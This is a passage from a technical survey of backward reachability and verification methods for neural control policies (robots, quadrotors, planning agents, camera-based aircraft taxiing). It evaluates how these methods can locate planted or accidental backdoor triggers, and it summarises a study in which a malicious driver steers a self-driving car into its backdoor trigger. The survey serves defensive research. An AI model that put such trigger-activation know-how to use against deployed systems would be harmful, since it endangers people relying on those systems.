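Rober and colleagues trained a small network to steer a ground robot around an obstacle. Starting from the left, the robot passes above or below the obstacle, depending on its exact starting position. A forward method that encloses all possible futures in one convex set also encloses the space between the two routes, which contains the obstacle, so it could not certify safety. HyBReach-LP did certify safety, because none of its backward sets touched the region where the robot started. It took 2.0 seconds with 12 parts, compared with 0.5 seconds for the forward method.

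They then trained a faulty policy that drives towards the obstacle from some states. This time the backward sets spread out until they included the starting region, and HyBReach-LP did not certify the policy. Of the experiments described here, this one is the closest to planting a trigger and looking for it by backward propagation. But it was an illustration with a known fault, which nobody tried to hide or make rare. The overlap could also have been a false alarm, since the sets were over-approximations.

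BReach-MILP also helped reveal a fault that nobody had planned, in a nonlinear version of the robot. It computed backward sets over nine steps and certified that the robot was safe when it started from its region on the left. But the sets extended far to the right of the obstacle, which they had not done for the linear robot. Rober and colleagues simulated the robot from states in the first backward set, and from some of them it drove straight into the obstacle.

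The cause was that the policy outputs the heading as an angle from 0 to 2π, where both ends mean "right". Just above the horizontal axis on the right-hand side, the correct heading is close to 0, and just below the axis it is close to 2π. A ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere between them it must output π, which means "left". In a narrow strip there, the policy turns the robot around and sends it into the obstacle. With angles from −π to π, the strip would have been on the left, where the robot starts.

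This strip is an accidental trigger in the sense used here, and backward propagation led people to it. But the policy had only two inputs, so they could draw the sets and see that something was odd. With 20 inputs, someone would have to notice this in a list of numbers.

The largest system tested was a quadrotor whose state is six numbers, three for position and three for velocity, with a policy that has two hidden layers of 20 units. With equal cuts, the method had to divide each dimension into five, making 15,625 parts, to prove that the quadrotor avoids the obstacle. This took 3,796 seconds. Solving the linear programs more efficiently and skipping the irrelevant ones reduced the time to 1,365 seconds, and guided cuts with 750 parts reduced it to 28 seconds.

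The first backward set lay entirely inside the target, so no state outside the target can ever enter it. Computing one step back is therefore enough for a guarantee over any number of steps. But the target was a box in all six dimensions, with each velocity between −1 and 1, so a quadrotor that flew through the same space at a speed of 2 would not count as reaching it.

### Tightening the region repeatedly

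According to *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), no scalable algorithm yet computes backward sets directly, so researchers look for better approximations. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) presents DRiPy, an algorithm that does not need limits on the actions. It starts from the whole operating region, computes a box around the backward set, and uses that box as the new operating region. The bounds on the dynamics are tighter over the smaller region, so the next box is smaller too. DRiPy stops after ten rounds, or earlier if a round shrinks the volume by less than about 1%.

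They compared it with their version of Rober and colleagues' nonlinear method on three benchmarks, going back five time steps. TORA models a cart, the unicycle benchmark models a simple car with four state variables, and the attitude benchmark models an aircraft's orientation and rotation with six. The table gives the results for the smallest controller on each benchmark.

| System | Earlier method: time | Earlier method: volume | DRiPy: time | DRiPy: volume |
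|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 1.1 s | 0.144 | 5.2 s | 0.042 |
| Unicycle | 5,501 s | 1,840 | 1,898 s | 40 |
| Attitude | 1,872 s | 373,000 | 1,166 s | 125 |

Part of the difference on the two harder systems arises because the earlier method often hit the time limit and had to report looser bounds. Even so, a set almost 3,000 times smaller leaves far fewer states to examine for a trigger.

Akinwande and colleagues also combine the two directions. To show that the system avoids an unsafe set, they carry the starting states forward for most of the horizon, carry the unsafe set backward for the last few steps, and check that the resulting sets do not overlap. For the unicycle, 47 steps forward and three backward took 292 seconds, while 50 steps forward took 1,303 seconds. But for the cart, the combination was about three times slower than forward analysis alone.

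### Exact sets

If the dynamics are linear and the policy uses ReLU units, the backprojection set can be described exactly. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) does this with hybrid zonotopes, which can represent many polytopes at once. An ordinary zonotope is the set of points reached by adding a fixed list of vectors to a centre, with each vector multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope also has vectors whose multiplier must be exactly −1 or 1, and linear equations that the multipliers must satisfy. Each choice of the two-valued multipliers gives one convex piece.

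The graph of a ReLU has two straight segments, one flat and one rising, so one two-valued multiplier can choose between them. Each hidden unit adds one two-valued multiplier, four continuous ones and three equations. To go back one step, the method adds equations requiring the dynamics to take the state and the policy's action into the target, and a formula gives the result directly.

The description grows only linearly with the number of steps. For the double integrator's policy, which has ten hidden units, going five steps back from a box-shaped target produces a description with 50 two-valued multipliers, 212 continuous ones and 160 equations. But checking whether the set contains any starting state requires solving a mixed-integer program, and 50 two-valued multipliers have about 10¹⁵ combinations. A solver can usually rule out most of them without trying each one, but in the worst case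 the solving time grows exponentially with the number of two-valued multipliers.

The program has a solution if and only if some starting state reaches the target in that number of steps. Any solution contains such a state, and the analyst can confirm this with a single rollout.

### Sets in which every state leads to the target

For nonlinear systems, an analyst who wants real examples needs an under-approximation. *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) computes one to prove that a system reaches a goal, but the same computation works if the "goal" is an unsafe state. BURNS samples states until it finds one that reaches the target after the required number of steps. It then uses a mixed-integer program to find the nearest state that might miss the target. Every state closer to the sample is certain to reach the target, so BURNS adds the box of these closer states to the under-approximation.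 Errors in approximating the dynamics can make the box too small but never too large.

The example was a robot whose state is two numbers and a policy with three layers of ten units, traced back seven steps. With five samples per step, the computation took 3.1 minutes and the boxes covered 59% of the states that reach the goal within seven steps. With 25 samples, it took 13.2 minutes and the boxes covered 94%. The seventh step took more than half the time, because the program for each step includes all the later ones.

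BURNS has to find a first state by chance, and with the toy policy, how hard that is depends on the dynamics. If the safe action moves the state towards the corner, about one random state in five leads into the trigger within six steps, so sampling becomes easier further back in time. If the safe action halves the coordinates, no sample can succeed, and BURNS as published would never stop sampling.

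Akinwande and colleagues had this problem when they reimplemented BURNS. It found larger sets than their own algorithms on the cart, but on the unicycle it returned no set with any volume, and on the attitude problem it found few if any suitable states with up to 50 million samples. Their alternative first computes an over-approximation with DRiPy and samples only inside it. It then fits a box among the successful samples and runs a forward analysis to check that the whole box reaches the target. This took two to three minutes on the unicycle and about an hour and a half on the attitude problem.

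The same order should suit a search for rare triggers, although nobody appears to have tried it on a planted one.

### When someone else controls part of the environment

A policy is often not the only thing that acts. Another driver, an opponent in a game or a gust of wind may also affect the next state. If w stands for this outside influence and W for everything it could be, the states that may lead to the target in one step are

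{ s : p(s, π(s), w) is in T for some w in W }.

The policy is fixed, but the analyst assumes the worst about everything else, so the set includes every state from which some disturbance could take the system to the target. Akinwande and colleagues call this a "may" set. From a state in a "must" set, the system reaches the target whatever the disturbance, so these states are dangerous even without an attacker. To rule out an attack, a defender needs an over-approximation of the may set.

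Suppose the toy policy's safe action halves both coordinates, so that the trigger is unreachable, and an adversary can then increase each coordinate by up to 0.49. From any state outside the triangle, the sum of the coordinates after one step is less than 1.99/2 + 0.98 = 1.975, so the trigger remains unreachable. But if the adversary can add 0.5, a step can take each coordinate x to x/2 + 0.5, which is the move halfway to 1. The triangle's legs then double at each step back, and after eight steps the adversary can reach the trigger from anywhere in the square. This small increase in what the adversary can do reverses the answer, so the result depends on how accurately the analyst estimates W.

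Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis*, apply this idea to traffic. They ask whether a malicious driver could create the traffic conditions that trigger the backdoor in a self-driving car while still driving plausibly. They take the trigger conditions as the target and compute the traffic states from which the malicious driver can reach them. In simulations that started from these states, the driver activated the trigger almost every time. As a defence, they suggest training the car to stay in states from which the malicious driver cannot reach the trigger.

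Li and colleagues assume that the trigger is already known, so a defender would first have to find it, perhaps from a preimage. They also treat the car's behaviour as part of the dynamics and estimate it from simulation data, without propagating anything through the policy's network. Their state consists of only two speeds and a distance. Because their sets are computed from an estimated model, they do not have the guarantee that HyBReach-LP gives for known dynamics.

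### Policies with memory

The methods above assume that the policy reads only the current state. A policy with memory also reads a list of numbers m that it updated at the previous step, so the same observation can lead to different actions. The analysis must then use the combined state (s, m), and the backward search must go through the memory's update rule as well as the dynamics.

Suppose a version of the toy policy takes the dangerous action once x₁ has been at least 0.9 three times in a row, and its memory counts the consecutive readings so far that meet this threshold. The preimage of the dangerous action contains every input with a count of 2 and x₁ ≥ 0.9, but this doesn't tell us whether the count ever reaches 2. One step further back, the count is 1 and x₁ is again at least 0.9. Another step back, the count is 0, which is its value at the start of every run. We now have the whole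 trigger sequence in reverse and know that it can begin from a fresh memory. We still don't know whether the environment, or an adversary, can produce three such readings in a row, because that depends on the dynamics of s.

A trained network's memory is perhaps 64 numbers with no obvious meaning, rather than a neat counter. Many combinations of these numbers never occur in practice, but a preimage computed over a box of memory values would include them too. Adding the 64 numbers to the quadrotor's six gives a state with 70. Dividing each number's range into five would make about 10⁴⁹ parts, compared with 15,625 for the quadrotor. Guided cuts would need far fewer parts, but there is no evidence that they would need few enough to be practical.

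The memory also makes the dynamics harder to analyze. Its update rule is generally nonlinear, which makes the combined system nonlinear even if the environment is linear. BReach-MILP handles nonlinear systems but requires a piecewise-linear network, which rules out common memory networks such as LSTMs because they use smooth functions and multiply their outputs together.

If a policy uses only a fixed number of past observations, an analyst can put those observations into the state instead. Ten observations from LavaWorld contain 1,470 numbers.

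Triggers made of another agent's actions, such as the sumo wrestler that stands still, add to both problems. The state must include the other agent's body, the search must cover its possible actions at every step, and the horizon must be at least as long as the trigger. If the wrestler has to stand still for 20 steps, a search that goes back only seven will find states partway through the trigger, but not the states where it begins.

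## Grouping states into a finite abstraction

In many planning problems, the state is a list of whole numbers, such as the positions of blocks on a table, and the policy chooses from a few moves. The number of states is finite but usually too large to list them all. Predicate abstraction, a technique from software verification, sorts the states into groups and searches a graph of those groups. It can prove that a policy is safe over runs of any length, while backprojection sets usually cover a fixed number of steps.

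### Groups and the transitions between them

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, applied the technique to neural policies. A predicate is a yes/no condition on the state, such as x = 7 or x ≤ y. States that give the same answer to every predicate form one group, also called an abstract state. The graph has a transition from group A to group B under action a if

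there is a state s in A such that π(s) = a, and a can take s to a state in B.

One such state, called the witness of the transition, is enough. A solver such as Marabou searches for a witness, and each query involves only one decision by the network. If we drop the condition π(s) = a, we get ordinary predicate abstraction, which covers everything the allowed actions could do.

Every unsafe run corresponds to a path in the graph. Suppose the policy can go from a start state s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on to an unsafe state sₙ. Each step is a witness for a transition between the groups of its two states, so the graph contains a path from the group of s₀ to the group of sₙ. Therefore, if no path leads from a group with a start state to a group with an unsafe state, no unsafe run exists. The graph can also contain paths that no run follows, because the witness for the transition into a group may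 end at one state and the witness for the transition out of it may start at another.

### A false path in a corridor

As an invented example, a robot moves along a corridor with three positions, x = 0, 1 and 2. Position 2 is the top of a staircase, where the robot falls and the run ends. A sign on the wall shows a number d from 0 to 9, which stays fixed during a run. The policy moves forward at position 0. At position 1 it waits if d is 7 or less and moves forward if d is 8 or 9, so the sign is a trigger. Every run starts at position 0 with d no higher than 5.

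We begin with two predicates, x ≥ 1 and x ≥ 2, which give one group for each position. The graph has a transition from position 0 to position 1 because the policy moves forward at position 0. It also has a transition from position 1 to position 2, whose witness is the state (1, 8), meaning x = 1 and d = 8. So the graph has a path from the start group to the staircase, with the actions "forward, forward".

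The path is false, because no run that starts with d ≤ 5 can follow it. The corridor allows it, since a robot that starts at (0, 3) and moves forward twice ends up at (2, 3), but the policy waits at (1, 3). In ordinary predicate abstraction, a path is false only when the environment doesn't allow its sequence of actions. That would happen here if a locked gate stopped the robot at position 1 whenever d was below 8.

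To remove the path, we compare (1, 3), where the policy waits, with the witness (1, 8), where it moves forward. They differ only in the sign, so we add the predicate d < 8. This splits each group in two. From the start group, the robot now goes to position 1 with d < 8 and waits there forever. No path leads to the staircase, so the policy is safe from every allowed start state.

If the solver had returned (1, 9) as the witness, the new predicate would have been d < 9. The state (1, 8) would then still be in the same group as (1, 3), and the false path would remain for another round.

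### The refinement loop

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann chose their predicates by hand. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated the choice with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Its algorithm starts with no predicates and repeats four steps.

1. It searches the graph for a path from a start group to an unsafe group. If there is none, the policy is safe.
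2. It takes the actions on this path and asks a solver whether they could lead from a start state to an unsafe state if the policy played no part. The query leaves out the network, so it is cheap. If the answer is no, the algorithm finds the first condition that cannot hold, adds it as a predicate and goes back to step 1.
3. If the answer is yes, the solver returns a concrete run, and the algorithm evaluates the network on each state in it. If the network always picks the required action, the run is real and the policy is unsafe.
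4. Otherwise, it takes the first state where the network picks another action, adds predicates that separate this state from the witness, and goes back to step 1.

Whenever the algorithm adds a condition, it also works out what must have been true at each earlier step of the path for that condition to hold. For x < 5 to hold after an action that adds 1 to x, x < 4 must hold before it. These earlier conditions are called weakest preconditions, and they become predicates too. This step works backward, but only along one path and through the environment's rules, not through the network.

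Step 3 checks only one run, so it can miss a real run with the same actions. To check all such runs at once, the solver would need a copy of the network for every step of the path, which quickly requires too much computation. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually reaches the right answer anyway, because each round separates at least two states that shared a group and there are only finitely many states. In the worst case, it must continue until every state has its own group.

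### Searching the same graph backward

Both algorithms search forward from the start states. The 2022 version builds every group that the policy can reach from them. It continues after finding an unsafe group, because it may still prove that other start groups are safe. The 2023 version starts with the groups whose predicates most resemble the unsafe condition, and stops as soon as it finds an unsafe group.

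A forward search visits only the groups reachable from states that the start condition allows. In the corridor, it never reaches the groups with d ≥ 8, so it proves the policy safe without finding the trigger. The proof is correct, but it no longer applies if someone changes the sign to 9.

To search backward, we begin with the unsafe groups, add every group that has a transition into one of them, and repeat until there is nothing to add. In the corridor, the two unsafe groups are position 2 with d < 8 and position 2 with d ≥ 8. No group at another position leads into the first. Position 0 with d ≥ 8 leads to position 1 with d ≥ 8, which leads into the second. Both of the groups added by the search have d ≥ 8, which is the rule behind the trigger.

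The list includes every state from which the policy can reach the staircase in any number of steps, for the same reason that a forward search cannot miss an unsafe run. It may also include states from which the policy cannot reach the staircase. With only the first two predicates, the backward search would have listed the entire corridor.

A backward search needs transitions between groups that the policy may never reach from the start states. Vinzent and colleagues (2022) mention that one could build the whole graph and use it to answer any safety question, but they found it crucial in practice to restrict the graph to reachable groups. With k predicates, there are up to 2ᵏ groups, or about a million for k = 20. Many combinations are contradictory, such as x ≥ 2 without x ≥ 1, and a backward search could skip groups that don't lead to anything on its list. If the dangerous region is small,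 this might leave few groups to examine, but none of the papers described here tests this possibility.

An analyst can also keep the forward algorithm and widen the start condition. If runs in the corridor may start with any number on the sign, the refinement loop finds a real path that begins at (0, 8) or (0, 9). But the loop stops once it finds a real path, so it could miss a second trigger.

### How large a problem the method can handle

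Vinzent and colleagues first tested the method on four kinds of planning problem. In Racetrack, a car must not hit a wall. In Blocksworld, the policy rearranges stacks of blocks without putting too many on the table. The 8-puzzle is a sliding-tile puzzle in which certain tile positions are forbidden. In Transport, a truck must not cross a bridge when its load is too heavy. The policies came from ordinary reinforcement learning and had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units each.

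With hand-chosen predicates, the run time was lowest for a medium number of them. Having too few slowed the queries about the network because each group covered a large region of inputs, while having too many made the number of groups grow very large. On the 8-puzzle, the method proved 4,839 of 4,900 start groups safe. An analyst could look for triggers first in the other 61, though these may also be safe.

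Simpler approaches did worse on most problems. Listing every state that the policy could reach took less than a second on Racetrack but ran out of memory on every other problem. Bounded model checking, which uses a solver to search for an unsafe run of a given length, never got beyond seven steps on the problems other than Racetrack.

The 2023 tests left out Racetrack and added smaller Blocksworld problems. The table gives the results for witness splitting, the method of adding predicates described above. A move in Blocksworld or the 8-puzzle can fail, which raises the cost of moving that block or tile. The cost-aware policies take these costs into account. "Unsolved" means the algorithm did not finish within 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

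| Problem | 2 layers of 16 | 2 layers of 32 | 2 layers of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | safe, 9 s | safe, 13 s | safe, 82 s |
| 6 blocks | safe, 4 min | safe, 5 min | safe, 1.6 h |
| 8 blocks | safe, 8.1 h | unsolved | unsolved |
| 8-puzzle | unsafe, 5 min | safe, 11.1 h | safe, 11.7 h |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware | safe, 6 min | safe, 10 min | safe, 7.0 h |
| 6 blocks, cost-aware | safe, 40 min | safe, 22 min | unsolved |
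| 8 blocks, cost-aware | unsafe, 3 min | unsolved | unsolved |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware | unsafe, 2.2 h | unsolved | unsolved |
| Transport | unsafe, 1 s | unsafe, 1 min | unsafe, 1 s |

The algorithm settled 20 of the 27 cases, 14 as safe and six as unsafe. The largest proof needed 128 predicates and 66 rounds. Vinzent and colleagues also translated the policies into the input language of nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker. nuXmv proved none of them safe but found the unsafe run faster in three of the six unsafe cases.

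False paths caused by the policy were a minority in most problems, but on Transport with 32 units per layer they accounted for 20 of the 22 rounds. The six unsafe runs were one to four steps long, so the tests show little about how the method would handle a trigger that takes 20 steps to unfold.

### Later versions

Witness splitting adds a predicate for every variable in which the two states differ, even if most of them don't affect the network's decision. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (2023), Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tried to add predicates only for the relevant variables. They start from the witness and use a solver to find variables that can move towards the other state's values without changing the decision, then treat the rest as relevant. This sometimes made the verification faster, but no version of the method was clearly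 best. The method may be more useful for describing a trigger, since it would identify the sign as the relevant variable even if the robot's state had 20 others.

Many policies choose only among actions that are possible in the current state, which makes the solver's queries more complicated. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) extended the method to such policies and made it several orders of magnitude faster than a basic implementation.

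Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, replaced neural policies with sums of decision trees trained to imitate them. The trees performed about as well and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify. However, a proof about the trees does not carry over to the network they imitate. If the trigger never appears in their training examples, the trees may not copy the backdoor. That would benefit someone who plans to use the trees, but analyzing them would not reveal the network's trigger.

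In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (2026), Schubert and Höller verify tree ensemble policies without grouping states. They represent sets of states exactly with binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes/no questions, and report that this takes less time and verifies more policies than predicate abstraction. Their search also runs forward, but one of their two methods first computes, for each action, the set of all states in which the policy chooses it. For a forbidden action, this set is the preimage.

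The 2022 and 2023 algorithms treat a move that can fail as if it might fail at the worst moment. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) instead bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state. For one policy with two layers of 64 units, in a version of the four-block problem where blocks can drop at random, the bounds were 17% and 19% after about two hours. The analysis finished on 16 of 32 cases, and the networks were no larger than in the earlier work. The probability is for the worst start state, so a rare start state that contains a trigger would not be averaged out, as it would be in a violation rate.

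### What a real path gives someone looking for a trigger

When the refinement loop finds a real path, it returns a start state and the sequence of actions that leads from there to the unsafe state. The predicates that describe the start state's group, such as "position 0 and d ≥ 8", give a first guess at the condition that triggers the behaviour. The algorithm has confirmed only one state in the group, so the others may be harmless. If moves can fail, the path may also depend on bad luck, and even a good policy might have reached the same unsafe state.

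A real path does not identify a pattern in raw observations. The policies in these tests read the state variables directly, so the predicates are conditions on things like block positions and truck loads, and they cannot describe a patch of pixels in the corner of a camera image. The analyst could add the pixels to the state, but would then need a model of how they change at each step, and a predicate about a single pixel would capture little of what the image shows.

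## Policies that act on camera images

A policy that steers by camera takes an image as input at each step, and a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels consists of 216,000 numbers. A preimage over that many inputs is very hard to compute and would mostly contain pictures that no camera could take. An analyst can instead work backward through the physical state of the system, which may be only a position and a heading, and then use a simulator to render the camera's view from the unsafe states.

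### From pixels to physical states

As with the Atari screen, an input domain that lets every pixel take any value would contain mostly meaningless images. Restricting it to images a camera could take is not easy. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) point out in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* that even defining which arrays of pixels are valid images is hard.

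The number of pixels is also a problem, because halving the range of each of the 216,000 numbers just once would give us 2^216,000 parts to check. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that each layer of image processing introduces error into the computed sets, which makes them loose. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), researchers who verified a network for taxiing aircraft first shrank its 200 × 360 colour images to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels.

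The physical state has far fewer numbers. Suppose we fix the environment E, for example a particular runway in the morning. The camera S then turns each state x into an image S(x, E), and the policy π turns the image into an action. Together they form a policy that depends only on the state:

π̂(x) = π(S(x, E)).

We can search backward through π̂ and the dynamics for the states that lead to failure, then use the simulator to render the image from each one. Some of these images do not cause the failure. If an aircraft is about to roll off the runway and no steering could prevent it, the search includes the image from that state whether or not the policy misreads it.

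### The tube and its value function

The backward reachable tube is the set of states from which the system enters the unsafe set at some time within a horizon. Chakraborty and Bansal compute it with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for systems that move continuously in time.

The method first measures how close a run comes to failing, rather than only whether it fails. The signed distance l(x) from state x to the unsafe set is positive outside the set, zero on its border and negative inside. The value function V(x, t) is the smallest value that l takes between time t and the end of the horizon, t_f, if the system is in state x at time t and follows the policy. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains that this minimum records the closest approach to the unsafe set. The tube contains every state with V(x, 0) ≤ 0.

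The value function satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

min{ ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x, π̂(x)), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, t_f) = l(x).

Here f gives how fast and in what direction the state moves under the policy, and ∇V is the gradient of V with respect to the state. The first term in the braces is the rate at which V changes along the run. It is zero if the closest approach still lies ahead, because V then stays constant as the system moves. The second term is the gap between the present distance and the closest approach, which is zero if the system is at its closest now. At least one term is always zero, and neither can be negative.

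A made-up example with a cart shows both. The cart moves along a track with a drop at position 10, so l(x) = 10 − x. The policy drives it right at 1 metre per second from positions above 5, and left from positions below 5. The horizon is four seconds. Above position 5, V(x, t) = 10 − x − (4 − t). V rises at a rate of 1 as time passes and falls at the same rate as the cart moves, so the first term is zero. Below position 5, the cart is already as close to the drop as it will get, so V equals l and the second term is zero. At time 0, V is zero or less from position 6 onward, so those positions form the tube.

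Reachability researchers usually define the tube differently. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) assumes an optimal controller and a worst-case disturbance, so the tube contains only states from which no controller could be sure of avoiding the unsafe set. A search for triggers needs the policy's own tube, which also includes states from which a better policy would have escaped. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore fix the action to the policy's output.

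A computer can solve the equation on a grid of states. It sets V equal to l at the final time, then steps backward, estimating the gradient at each grid point from the neighbouring points. This requires the policy's action only at the grid points. No equation for turning states into images is available, but a simulator can produce the image at each of these points instead.

### The runway marking

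Chakraborty and Bansal tried the method on a simulated Cessna 208B that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A camera on its right wing takes images, and a neural network uses each one to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A fixed formula turns the two estimates into a steering command. The state consists of the aircraft's true distance from the centreline, its position along the runway and its true heading error. The aircraft is off the runway when it is 10 metres or more from the centreline.

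They laid a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 points over 22 metres across the runway, 150 metres along it and 56 degrees of heading. At each of the 1,030,301 points, the flight simulator X-Plane rendered the camera image, and the network and formula turned it into a steering command. They then solved the equation backward on the grid, collected the images from the states in the tube and looked for what the failures had in common.

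They also computed the tube for an ideal network that always estimates correctly, to separate the real network's mistakes from the limits of the aircraft. The real network's tube was larger, especially near the edges of the runway. When the aircraft is close to an edge and faces away from the centreline, the camera captures little of the runway and the estimates are poor. The tube was also larger on the right of the centreline than on the left, because the camera is on the right wing and has a better view of the runway when the aircraft is on the left.

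At 110 metres along the runway, the tube bulged in the corner where the aircraft starts on the right with a negative heading. When Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a run from a state in the bulge, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, and the aircraft followed the marking off the runway.

They confirmed the cause by covering the marking with a runway-coloured patch, after which the aircraft taxied successfully from the same starting state. They also computed the tube for nine in the evening, and the bulge was gone. The marking was too dark for the network to detect, so the aircraft did better at night than in the morning. Finally, they blended the marking as it looked in the morning into the night image from that state. The error in the estimated distance from the centreline grew as the marking got brighter.

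Darkness did not help near the left edge at 190 metres, where the night tube was larger than the morning one. From one of the extra states, the network steered off the runway at night because it could not detect the centreline properly, but it taxied without trouble in the morning.

The marking is a trigger that nobody planted. It switches the policy from safe to dangerous behaviour, and removing it restores the safe behaviour. It is an ordinary part of the runway, so in Ashcraft and Karra's terms it is in-distribution, like their cross of lava. The analysts did not have to suspect runway markings beforehand, because they could see where to look from the shape of the tube.

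The tests show less about the marking as a pattern. The masking test covered one starting state, and the blending test measured the network's error rather than whether the aircraft left the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal report no test with the marking painted elsewhere on the runway, so we don't know whether an attacker could use it there.

### What the time saving means

The analysis took about 6.5 hours, mostly for rendering images and running the network. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every state on the grid would have taken about 67.5 days, at an average of 6 seconds per run.

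The figures don't quite agree. About 970,000 runs of 6 seconds fit in 67.5 days, which is close to the number of grid points, but the paper reports about 10⁵ starting states, which would take only a week. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) gives a similar estimate of about 70 days for 10⁶ runs, so the 10⁵ is probably a slip and the 67.5 days is about right.

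The comparison is also between two ways of mapping every failure on the grid, and finding the first failure is much easier. A random search needed 145 runs on average to hit one instance of the marking failure, or about 15 minutes at 6 seconds each. In 6.5 hours, a tester could do 3,900 random runs and expect to hit it about 27 times. The tester would still have to notice that these failures had a common cause, which the tube makes easier by showing them as one connected region.

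Much of the reduction in computation comes from rendering each grid state only once. An ordinary simulation renders a new image at every step of every run, even when many runs pass through nearly the same state. A tester could avoid this repeated rendering by storing the steering commands at the grid points and interpolating between them during forward runs. The comparison of computation does not include that option, so we cannot tell how much of the advantage comes from working backward.

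Random testing has found unplanted visual triggers too. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) simulated over 4,000 random runs of a Boeing taxiing system, also in X-Plane, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of them. They plotted the results against time of day, weather and position, and found that the network failed where another runway crossed the aircraft's runway, and that the aircraft's shadow caused errors on clear afternoons. They confirmed the second cause by switching off shadows in the simulator, which made the afternoon fluctuations disappear.

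### A robot indoors

Chakraborty and Bansal's second study used a wheeled robot that drives to a goal through simulated office buildings. Its state consists of five numbers that give its position, heading, speed and turning rate. The network takes a colour image, the robot's speed and turning rate, and the goal's position as input, and outputs a nearby point to drive to. A separate planner computes the path.

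This time they computed the set of states from which the robot reaches its goal without hitting anything, and treated all other states as unsafe. Those could include some states from which the robot hits nothing but doesn't reach its goal in time. The grid had 51 × 51 × 21 × 21 × 21 points, or about 24 million.

The robot clipped table corners and chair legs, and tried to drive through gaps too narrow for it. From some states it drove straight into a particular wall, although it only had to continue along a hallway. When Chakraborty and Bansal changed the wall's colour to that of another wall, the network output a sensible point on the floor instead, so the original colour seems to act as another accidental trigger. The robot also ran into a glass door, through which the floor on the other side was visible to its camera.

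The computation took 6.5 days, including six days of rendering images and querying the network. Simulating every grid state forward would have taken an estimated 11,000 days. This estimate is extrapolated from only ten runs, which averaged 40 seconds each, and is again for a complete map. The paper does not report how long a random search would take to find the wall or the glass door.

### What the grid and the simulator miss

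The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The taxiing study took about 23 milliseconds per grid point. At that rate, a grid with 101 points along each of five dimensions instead of three would take more than seven years. The indoor study was feasible because it used only 21 points for the heading and for each speed. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) describes grid methods as practically intractable beyond about five dimensions, and *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) describes the same obstacle.

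Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some larger systems, including a quadrotor with ten state variables, into smaller ones and solve each separately. Splitting is unlikely to help much when the policy acts on camera images, because each image depends on the position and heading together, and the policy's action depends on the whole image.

The grid can also miss a failure that lies between its points. In the taxiing study, neighbouring points were 0.22 metres apart across the runway, 1.5 metres along it and 0.56 degrees in heading. A trigger visible only from a one-metre stretch of runway could fall between two rows of points. This may not matter much for steering, since the aircraft crosses such a stretch in a fifth of a second, but it would matter for a policy that can do something irreversible in a single step.

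Bansal and colleagues note that a finer grid gives a more accurate tube, but their theory assumes that the motion changes gradually from one state to the next. A planted trigger may change the policy's action abruptly. The grid tube is therefore neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation. An analyst can confirm a failure by simulating it, but an empty tube does not prove that the policy is safe.

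A planted trigger poses a more basic problem because the method covers only images the simulator can render. If an attacker trains the network to swerve at a yellow sticker and the simulated runway has no yellow sticker, the trigger never appears in any image and the tube looks normal. The method would also miss the printable patches that Huang and colleagues used on their robot. The analyst could add stickers to the simulation, but would then have to guess what they look like, which working backward was supposed to avoid. Treating a sticker's position, size and colour as extra state variables would let the analyst search instead of guessing, but it would add at least four dimensions to the grid.

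### Replacing the camera with a network

To rule out failures between grid points, an analyst has to bound the images the camera could produce across a whole region of states. X-Plane has no equations that a verifier can use for this. Some researchers therefore train a small neural network to generate the image for each state, then analyse this network, the policy and the dynamics together. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) did this for the taxiing problem with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to produce realistic images.

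Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, report the most complete results so far on a benchmark in which a car must brake before it hits an obstacle. The state space, made up of the car's distance from the obstacle and its speed, is divided into 10,000 cells. They first simulated random runs from each cell and marked the cell as unsafe if any run failed. They then tried to prove that no run from the remaining cells could fail, first with forward analysis alone and then with forward and backward analysis together.

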